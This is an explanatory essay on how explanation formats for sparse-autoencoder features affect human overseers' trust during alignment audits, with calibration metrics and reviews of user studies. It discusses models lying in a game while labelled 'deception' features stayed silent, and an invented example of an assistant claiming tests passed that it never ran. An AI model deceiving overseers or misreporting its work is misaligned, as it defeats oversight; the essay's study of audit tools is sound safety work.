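# Which explanation formats help human overseers calibrate trust in model internals

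## What an overseer sees when inspecting a model's internals

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Interpretability is the study of the intermediate numbers to learn what a model represents while it works. One reason to study them is safety, since they might reveal aims or habits that the model's developers did not intend and that its written answers may not show. An investigation that looks for such aims or habits is called an alignment audit.

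An overseer usually reads an explanation of a model's internal numbers, not the raw numbers themselves. The explanation usually takes one of four forms: a short label, a list of examples, several possible meanings with a probability on each, or a score for how well a description predicts the model's activity. Any of these can be wrong, or can be right about less than the reader assumes. The goal is for the overseer to believe an explanation about as strongly as it deserves. No study seems to have shown people all four formats for the same model internals and compared the results, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as people deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice.

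### Activations, neurons and features

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that a model computes internally while processing text or images. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a long list of numbers for each token at every layer. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation at each token is one number.

Inspecting neurons one at a time to find out what each responds to mostly fails. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) notes that most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. Such a neuron might fire on both legal citations and cake recipes, and no useful one-line description covers both.

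*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual account of how models represent concepts, which rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many activation numbers. The second is that a model fits in more directions than it has numbers to store them by making the directions almost perpendicular. If both are true, researchers should look for directions instead of studying single neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers treat as one thing to explain, and it "fires" when its value is above zero.

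The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Suppose the model's activation at some token is the list $x$. The SAE first encodes it, computing a value for every feature $i$ in the dictionary:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers learned in training, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Most features come out at zero and drop away. The SAE then decodes, adding up the directions $d_i$ of the features that remain, each multiplied by its value, to get an approximate copy of the original:

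$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs to minimise $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$. The first term penalises the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the second penalises feature activity, which keeps the number of active features small. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

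According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the dictionaries typically contain 16,384 to 262,144 features, with under 1% of them active on any one input. The public collections examined in *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) fall in this range: about 16,000 and 262,000 features in Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind built for its open Gemma 3 models, and 32,000 and 128,000 in Llama Scope. In 2024, Anthropic built much larger dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on a given token on average.

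Anthropic's three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% that no overseer could find by browsing features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

A neuron is part of the model, whereas an SAE feature is something a second network learned about the model, a distinction Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) stress in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. An explanation of a feature can therefore fail because the feature represents the model poorly or because the words describe the feature poorly, and an overseer who sees only the words can't tell which.

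### Where the words come from

At a minute per feature, one person would need about two years of full-time work to inspect a dictionary of 262,144 features. Researchers who inspect features by hand usually settle for a sample of around a hundred, according to Kim and colleagues. They use language models for the rest.

Paulo and colleagues describe a typical pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave another language model (the explainer) 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it for a description. Finally, a language model acting as scorer used the description to predict which passages in a mixed set made the feature fire. They scored the description by how well those predictions matched the feature's actual firing. Writing descriptions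 this way costs about $200 per million features.

Small choices in this process change what the overseer reads. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only the strongest firings, it tended to write specific descriptions that missed much of what the feature did. When they sampled evenly from strong and weak firings, some descriptions became so broad that they meant little. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes the ten passages where the feature fires most strongly and an instruction to start directly with the concept, not with "This feature activates...". This is a sensible way to save space, but it removes the phrase that would remind a reader that the label is a guess about when the feature fires.

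A deeper problem, according to Kim and colleagues, is that language models both write and grade the explanations, with very little human checking. There are no known correct explanations to compare them against. If the explainer and scorer tend to make the same errors, a wrong description can still get a good score.

Most people view the results on a website, and the best known is Neuronpedia. Its page for each feature shows the feature's description and score beside examples of text that activates it. Neuronpedia's demonstration page, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets visitors browse safety-relevant features in Gemma 3 27B, the largest model of that family. The site has also begun to offer natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text without using a dictionary of features.

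### A made-up feature called "deception"

The formats are easier to compare using a single example, a feature labeled "deception". The feature and its numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 sampled firings, 550 come from stories in which a character lies, 300 from legal or news text about fraud, and 150 from an AI assistant stating something that it internally represents as false.

| Format | What the overseer would see for the invented feature |
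|---|---|
| Label | Deception |
| Example list | "I was home all night," said Marcus, hiding his muddy boots. / The firm billed clients for work it never did. / An assistant reports that all tests passed, though it ran none. / *Does not fire:* The witness had simply misremembered the date. |
| Weighted alternatives | A character lies in a story, 55%; legal or news text about fraud, 30%; an assistant states what it represents as false, 15% |
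| Scored simulation | "Deception" predicts the feature's activity with a score of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match |

The passage about the witness is a near miss, an input that resembles the examples that activate the feature but does not activate it. All four rows describe the same feature and none contains a false statement, but an overseer who reads only the top row could easily conclude that the feature activates when the model lies, a case that accounts for 15% of the sample.

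The example is also easier than a real case. Because it is invented, we can stipulate that the assistant contradicts its own internal representation in 150 of the passages. With a real model, nobody could identify those passages just by reading them. An assistant that reports passing tests it never ran, for example, may be confused rather than contradicting its internal representation.

### Four things a reader might conclude

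A display like this can lead a reader to any of four claims, and each asks more of the evidence than the one before:

1. The feature fires on X.
2. The feature fires only on X.
3. The feature causes behaviour Y.
4. The model intended Z.

Examples can show that a feature fires on X, at least in the sampled text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for four features with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had a language model rate how well about 1,000 firings of each feature matched its description, and the strong firings matched well.

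It is much harder to show that a feature fires only on what its name describes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, argues that naming a feature from its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the other finding, since strong firings can be almost all about the bridge while weaker ones occur on other bridges and tourist attractions, as Anthropic's team reported. Whether the name is a good one therefore depends on how strong a firing the overseer is looking at.

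A feature that fires only on X may also miss a lot of X. Tian and colleagues tested for this by having a language model write new passages that resembled a feature's firing examples, then checking whether the feature fired on them. Among 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored 0.9 or better, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to trigger a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for genuine firing text, so poor passages don't explain the failures. The 82 features are only about 6% of the total, but they look just like the others on a display that shows only firings. An auditor who takes a quiet "deception" feature as good news is assuming that it isn't one of them.

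None of this shows how a feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) considers both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's influence on what the model writes. A feature's effect can be clear even when the inputs that activate it are hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. To show that a feature causes something, researchers have to force its value up or down and watch the output. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announcement, a model that would otherwise have said it had no personal preferences declares a fondness for plundering when a "pirate" feature is switched on.

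An overseer who finds a representation of deception in a model is still far from knowing whether the model intends to deceive. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. For example, a model needs some representation of deception to follow the plot of a detective novel.

Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put models in a game that rewarded them for lying about their role. In a Gemma model, most of the features that an automated pipeline had labelled as deception did not activate during the lies. In a Llama model, turning such features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same method did stop a model from mentioning bananas. The study is small, and the paper describes its findings as preliminary. The results don't show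 whether the labels were wrong or the feature dictionary never captured this kind of lying, but either would be a problem for an overseer who relies on the label "deception".

### Trust, and trust in what?

The vocabulary for this comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is relying on a system more than it merits and failing to monitor it properly, while disuse is ignoring a system that could have helped. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become frequent when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is. The invented feature would be prone to this, because an overseer who got an alert every time the model summarised a novel would soon stop reading the alerts.

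Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the act of depending on the agent. People often rely on tools they trust, but someone short of time may rely on a tool they doubt or not use one they trust.

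Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also consider resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A person who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution, even if their trust is about right on average.

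These ideas apply to explanations with little change. Trust calibration is the match between a reader's confidence in a claim and how often such claims are true. If an overseer is 80% sure of each of a hundred labels, about eighty should be correct. Overtrust is more confidence or reliance than the claim's accuracy warrants. Resolution corresponds to discrimination, the ability to tell correct explanations from incorrect ones.

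It is hard to know how much trust a system deserves. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) define calibration as a balance between human trust and a system's actual trustworthiness, but concede that verifying the match is practically unattainable. Their study of 196 people used a weaker criterion, whether participants trusted objectively better systems more than worse ones.

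Lee and See also ask what is being trusted. With a display of model internals, it could be the model or the explanation of the model, and the two can deserve very different amounts of trust. Suppose careful testing showed that a feature fired when, and only when, an assistant was lying, and suppose it fired throughout a conversation. The overseer should then trust the explanation a great deal and the model hardly at all.

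People do not reliably distinguish these kinds of trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the wider explainable AI field, cites evidence that explanations can produce unwarranted trust in the model itself. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that people sometimes trust a system simply because of the illusion of an explanation. So when an experiment shows that an explanation raised trust, one has to ask which kind of trust rose and whether the increase was warranted.

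## Measuring whether an explanation improves trust or only raises it

An explanation might raise an overseer's confidence that a feature's label is right from 60% to 80%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often such labels are right, and on whether the explanation would have raised the overseer's confidence just as much if the label were wrong. Researchers can't determine either by asking people how much they trust a system. They need a set of claims they already know to be true or false, and a way to score overseers' confidence in those claims against the known answers.

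### Two readers with the same average trust

Say a reader gives each of $N$ claims a probability $p_i$ of being true. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the typical distance between how sure the reader is and how often the reader is right. Researchers sort the judgements into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of judgements $n_m$ in it:

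$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m\bigr|$$

A reader who is 80% sure of a group of claims, 60% of which are true, has a gap of 0.2 in that bin.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

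Discrimination needs its own measure. The usual one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. Pick one true claim and one false claim at random. The AUROC is the probability that the reader was more confident in the true one, counting a tie as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_T N_F}\sum_{i\ \text{true}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{false}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

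Here $N_T$ and $N_F$ are the numbers of true and false claims. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUROC does not change if a reader becomes ten points surer of every claim, so it is useful for identifying explanations that only raise trust.

Overseers also have to act on what they read, so two error rates matter: the share of wrong claims they accept, which reflects overtrust, and the share of correct claims they reject, which reflects distrust.

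In an invented example, two readers judge ten feature labels, six of which are right. Reader A is 60% sure of every label. Reader B is 90% sure of six labels, five of which are right, and 15% sure of the other four, one of which is right. Each reader accepts any label they think is more likely right than wrong.

| Measure | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.00 | 0.08 |
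| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Right labels rejected | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Reader A is perfectly calibrated but gives every label the same trust score, so the scores don't help identify bad labels. Reader B is slightly miscalibrated but catches three of the four bad labels. Reporting only average trust would show no difference between them, and reporting only calibration error would make Reader A look better.

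The Brier score gets the order right because it combines both qualities. If $a_k$ is the share of true claims among the $n_k$ claims that a reader rated at confidence level $p_k$, and $\bar{a}$ is the share of true claims overall, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

The first term penalises miscalibration, the second rewards sorting the claims into better and worse groups, and the third depends only on the claims. The sum is 0 − 0 + 0.24 for Reader A and about 0.007 − 0.082 + 0.24 for Reader B.

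If a fluent explanation raises all of Reader A's judgements from 60% to 80%, the calibration error rises to 0.20, the Brier score worsens to 0.28, and the AUROC stays at 0.50. The explanation would still look successful on a trust questionnaire, because Reader A's trust increased.

### Arguments for an answer, and arguments on both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The study used exam problems rather than model internals, but its readers, like overseers, had to decide whether to believe claims they couldn't easily check.

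The participants were high-school graduates, who were given mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They knew enough to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answer to each. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and four of the eight problems were the same for everybody. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

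The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace (the text the model, DeepSeek R1, generated before answering), a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote the arguments afterwards. The table rearranges the paper's figures and adds the difference between the two acceptance rates, a simple measure of discrimination.

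| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

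People who read a one-sided argument accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who read no explanation and 47% for people who read arguments on both sides. The difference column shows that the full reasoning trace helped people separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided explanation did, and that even the one-sided argument helped more than no explanation. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones as people who read no explanation, while those who read both sides accepted somewhat more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore better for an auditor who would rather recheck a good label than miss a bad one.

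But the pattern may be due to chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals of about −3 to 25 points for the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments, and about −7 to 21 points for the 7-point gap between two-sided arguments and no explanation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed four of these judgements. The paper's tables give no margins of error.

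The last column shows false trust, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased it, but in their table it was highest when people saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but the way the rate is calculated also matters. Because it is a share of accepted answers, an explanation can lower it by getting people to accept more right answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones, as happened with the one-sided argument. The rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates but only one answer in ten were wrong, false trust with a one-sided argument would be about 8%, not 44%. The share of wrong claims that people accept is more useful to an auditor because it doesn't depend on how often the AI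 is wrong.

Participants were not good judges of which explanations helped. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace in 57%, although people with the trace told correct answers from incorrect ones at least as well. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged only 56% correctly in the first case, compared with 67% in the second. They seem to have noticed real problems when they found a trace unhelpful, since most of those answers were wrong.

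Showing a feature's label beside the examples that activate it most strongly is much like the one-sided condition, because overseers see only evidence chosen for fitting the label. The experiment gives some reason to worry about this format, though not a strong one.

### Longer explanations and better-liked ones

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Pafla and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on 136 people answering questions about a text, with an AI that was right half the time. People who trusted the AI more did worse. Two groups who saw no explanation outperformed those who saw some common types, including explanations written by ChatGPT, although the performance differences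 between conditions were not statistically significant overall. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study's design partly built in the link between distrust and good performance, because a suspicious person has an advantage when half the answers are wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 participants each read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right, rather than give a yes-or-no judgement. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' AUROC was 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The probabilities that the models themselves assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey most of it to readers.

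In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. For one model, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short version 34. A third version gave no reasoning, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident after short explanations than after bare statements, and most confident after long ones. But they didn't get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference.

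The wording did help when it matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In those cases, both calibration and discrimination were better than with ordinary explanations. But the researchers picked out these cases after collecting the data, and didn't test a system that matched its tone to its confidence as it answered. Participants' own final answers to the multiple-choice questions also didn't become more accurate. *Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, reports a similar result from a preregistered study of 559 people solving problems like those in law-school admission tests, in which showing a summary of the model's reasoning didn't change performance.

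People cannot always say which format works best for them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a study in which 50 people looked at six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. One task included both correct reasoning and reasoning with a planted error. A false alarm means a participant saw an error in correct reasoning.

| Layout of the reasoning | Preferred by | False alarms | Planted errors located | Reliance rating (1–5) |
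|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Majority result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

The most popular layout, the plan, had the second-highest false-alarm rate, and participants located only 57% of the planted errors in it. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. When asked which layout best supported critical evaluation, the largest group chose the series of smaller problems, which had the most false alarms but was second-best for locating errors.

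I put more weight on the mismatch between preference and performance than on the ranking. Each participant judged only one example of each layout in this task, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% could be the difference between two people out of 26 and five out of 24. The reliance ratings, which Lim and colleagues discuss under trust calibration, came from problems on which all six layouts had reached the right answer. They measure how willing people were to rely on the reasoning, but without any wrong answers, they can't show whether that willingness was well placed.

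### Showing people the model's internals

Two experiments from the MIT Media Lab come closer to the overseer's task. In the first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half saw a circular chart of predictions for how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The others saw only definitions of the traits.

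The predictions came from the model's activations. For each trait, the researchers averaged the activations while the model displayed the trait and subtracted the average while it displayed the opposite, which gave a direction $b$. They then took the activation $a$ at the last token of the user's instructions and computed $s = a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert$, which measures how far $a$ extends along $b$. They rescaled $s$ to set the length of a segment in the chart.

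People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. Afterwards they trusted their chatbot more than the other group did, at 5.60 against 5.13 ($p = .042$). But they revised their instructions about as often (1.64 versions against 1.58), ended up with chatbots that had similar traits, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

Even the rise in trust is doubtful. The group with the chart started out slightly more trusting, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The reported difference in trust was also the only one of the paper's ten comparisons of questionnaire answers to reach significance. If the display did raise trust, we can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted, because the study never compared each person's trust with how well their chatbot behaved. The study does show that people need some kind of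 help, since participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse before seeing any chart. For example, they expected more honesty and less sycophancy than the model's activations indicated.

The second experiment, by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, is the nearest thing to a comparison of display formats for a language model's internals. It had 246 participants in three groups. One saw no readings, one saw a fixed chart computed from the chatbot's instructions, and one saw a chart that changed after every message, along with a history of each trait and alerts when one shifted sharply. After chatting for ten minutes, everyone rated the chatbot on six traits. The researchers measured the error as

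$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(\text{rating}_t - \text{score}_t)^2}$$

where the score is the average reading from the model's activations during the conversation. Both displays reduced this error, and the changing one reduced it more than the fixed one. The displays also tempered participants' overconfidence in their ability to predict the chatbot.

This is encouraging, but the result has a serious limitation because participants were scored against the same readings that the display showed. A participant who copied the final chart without looking at the conversation would have scored well. The group with the fixed chart never saw the readings change, so it had less of the information used to score it. The researchers did check the readings separately against instructions written to produce a trait at a chosen strength, and the two matched closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.90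 for every trait). But the experiment never showed anyone a wrong reading, so although it demonstrates that people can learn what a display shows about a model, it doesn't test whether they would notice when the display is mistaken. Its "calibration error" also differs from the ECE, since it compares ratings of a trait with readings of that trait and involves no probability of being right.

People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface of the same name that shows a language model's claims about research papers beside the evidence for them. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered their stated trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

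Other work with model internals tests whether people understand a feature, without asking how sure they are. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people predicted which image would strongly activate part of a vision model after seeing natural images, artificially generated ones, or none. Natural images helped more than artificial ones. The study compared formats directly, but both were kinds of example, and it scored people on correct predictions.

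More recent studies have been small or have compared something else. For *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators each used written descriptions of 50 features to distinguish text that made a feature fire from similar text that did not. They got 43.67 right on average with descriptions from the paper's own system and 31.67 with those from an alternative. This test compares ways of writing descriptions, not formats for displaying them. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) involved 21 people and two neurons. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares images with text descriptions for the same visual features, using 5,000 pairs of test images for each dataset and model, but the reader is a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and its performance may be weak evidence of how people would perform.

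Some human ratings don't even measure whether a label is right. Researchers have often shown people the inputs that make a neuron fire most strongly and asked how well a description fits them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this method leaves out inputs that make the neuron fire more weakly and doesn't test whether the neuron fires on everything that fits the description. The earlier label "deception" could get a perfect score on such a test.

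None of these experiments compares all four formats on the same features by mixing in wrong explanations and asking people how likely each explanation is to be right. A related problem came up in interviews for *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where some people trying a tool for browsing features found that short snippets didn't give enough context to tell what a feature represented. The paper concludes that users need better ways to test their own understanding.

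### What a fair comparison would need

The hardest requirement is a set of explanations whose truth is known, including false ones. Researchers could make false labels by giving one feature another feature's label, but readers who also see examples would spot most of these immediately. Labels that are nearly right would be a better test, such as "deception" for a feature that fires only on accounts of financial fraud. Each label also has to make a claim specific enough to check. "This feature represents deception" is too vague, but researchers can test "this feature fires on at least 80% of new passages in which a character lies" by collecting such passages and running the model on them.

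Readers should have no other way to check the claim. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 62% with arguments on both sides. People who couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly with no explanation and 57% with arguments on both sides. These subgroups are small, but testing people who can already solve the problem clearly reveals little about an explanation. With model internals, the equivalent is someone who can open the feature's page and browse more examples. A researcher also has to decide whether the formats should draw on the same evidence. An example list might do better than a label because it contains more information, not because people read examples better.

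Next, readers should state probabilities, and their pay should depend on them. Palod and colleagues paid for accuracy but recorded confidence on a seven-point scale, which rules out an ECE or a Brier score. Steyvers and colleagues collected probabilities but paid a flat fee. Deducting money in proportion to the Brier score would combine the two. If a reader really believes that a claim has probability $q$ of being true and reports $p$, the expected penalty is

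$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $p = q$, so overseers earn the most by reporting their actual confidence. A bonus for each correct yes-or-no judgement doesn't create this incentive, because a correct answer earns the same whether the overseer is 51% or 99% confident.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) met several of these conditions in a different field. In the preregistered study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions with known diagnoses, and could earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of the predictions. Each person got one of five introductions to the system, then saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The set of cases explained substantially more of the variation in the results than the introduction did. Only the introduction that disclosed the system's limitations reliably affected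 calibration, and only for judgements of individual cases.

A study comparing formats should show each feature in every format, with different people seeing different combinations. Otherwise a format could do best because it was given the easy features. The procedure should also be the same for every format, since asking readers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's (a form of cognitive forcing) can reduce overreliance by itself. Ventura and colleagues also found that people hardly distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate, so a study would lose little by asking only for a probability.

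The share of false explanations also matters. Making half of them false is convenient for statistics, but it rewards general suspicion, and an overseer whose labels are mostly right faces a different problem. Researchers could run the experiment with two or three different shares to see whether the same format performs best each time.

Finally, the experiment has to be large. Each condition would need around 730 judgements of wrong claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 54% and 47% of wrong answers accepted. If each person judged four wrong claims, that would take more than 180 people per condition, and over 900 for four formats and a group with no explanation. Giving each person 40 claims, as Steyvers and colleagues did, would considerably reduce the number of people needed, but by less than fivefold, because one person's judgements tend to reflect the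 same habits.

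## Giving a feature one short label

A label is a short phrase or sentence stating what a feature responds to. It is usually the first thing an overseer reads about a feature, and in a list of search results it may be the only thing. Because a label summarizes thousands of firings in a few words, it can fit most of them and still mislead an overseer about the one they are examining.

### What one phrase leaves out

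Suppose an explainer reads 40 of the 1,000 firings of the invented "deception" feature, chosen at random. It will almost certainly see some of the 150 in which an assistant states what it internally represents as false, since the chance of drawing none is about $0.85^{40}$, or 0.15%. The explainer loses the distinction later, when it picks one word that also covers the stories and the fraud reports. It could miss a rarer pattern entirely. If 1% of the firings came from descriptions of chess traps, a sample of 40 would include none of them about two times in three ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$).

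The label also leaves out exceptions. A reader who sees only "Deception" can't tell whether the feature also activates on honest mistakes, sarcasm or a bluff at poker. The label is the same for a barely positive activation and the highest on record, although weak activations are often the ones that don't fit. It also doesn't show whether the explainer found an obvious theme in forty passages or found nothing in common and guessed.

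### From text about lying to a lying model

A feature labeled "deception" may be active when a character is deceiving someone or when the text only mentions deception. The label doesn't specify a deceiver, so the reader has to supply one, and an auditor looking for a dishonest model already suspects the model.

The auditor makes this mistake in small steps. The examples support the claim that this feature fires on text about lying, and the explainer shortens that claim to "Deception". The auditor sees the label next to an assistant's reply and thinks "the deception feature is active here", then "there is deception here", and then "the model is lying". Each thought sounds like a rewording of the last, but the auditor has moved from a claim about a kind of text to a claim about what the model believes and is trying to do.

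Even when looking only at assistant replies, an auditor can't tell from a short label how much to trust a feature. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 replies, 20 of which are lies, and the feature fires on all 20. It also fires on 2% of the honest replies, because people ask assistants for help with crime novels and questions about fraud law. That adds about 200 honest replies, so only 9% of the flagged replies are lies. If the feature fired on just 0.01% of honest replies, about 95% of the flagged replies would be lies. "Deception" would be a reasonable label in both cases, but the auditor should trust it much more in the second.

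### Too broad and too narrow

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether a neuron fires on everything its label describes and on nothing else. The researchers sampled 300 labels from roughly the best-scoring 0.6% of those GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire, and the language model judged whether each one fit the label.

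If $E$ is the set of test items that fit the label and $A$ is the set that makes the neuron fire, their two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Low precision means that a label is too broad, and low recall means that it is too narrow. Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the items that fit their labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, missed "Thursday" in one test sentence. Recall averaged 0.50, so half the items that made the neurons fire didn't fit their labels.

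Huang and colleagues also distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. To test for use, they gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced a labelled neuron's value with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts through to the output.

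Labels for SAE features may be more accurate than these, because most single neurons are polysemantic. The test was also strict, since it counted any value above zero as firing. But both kinds of error also occur with SAE features. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature for the Dart programming language whose default label on Neuronpedia was about web development and programming in general. When a language model wrote a sentence about HTML to match that label, the feature didn't fire.

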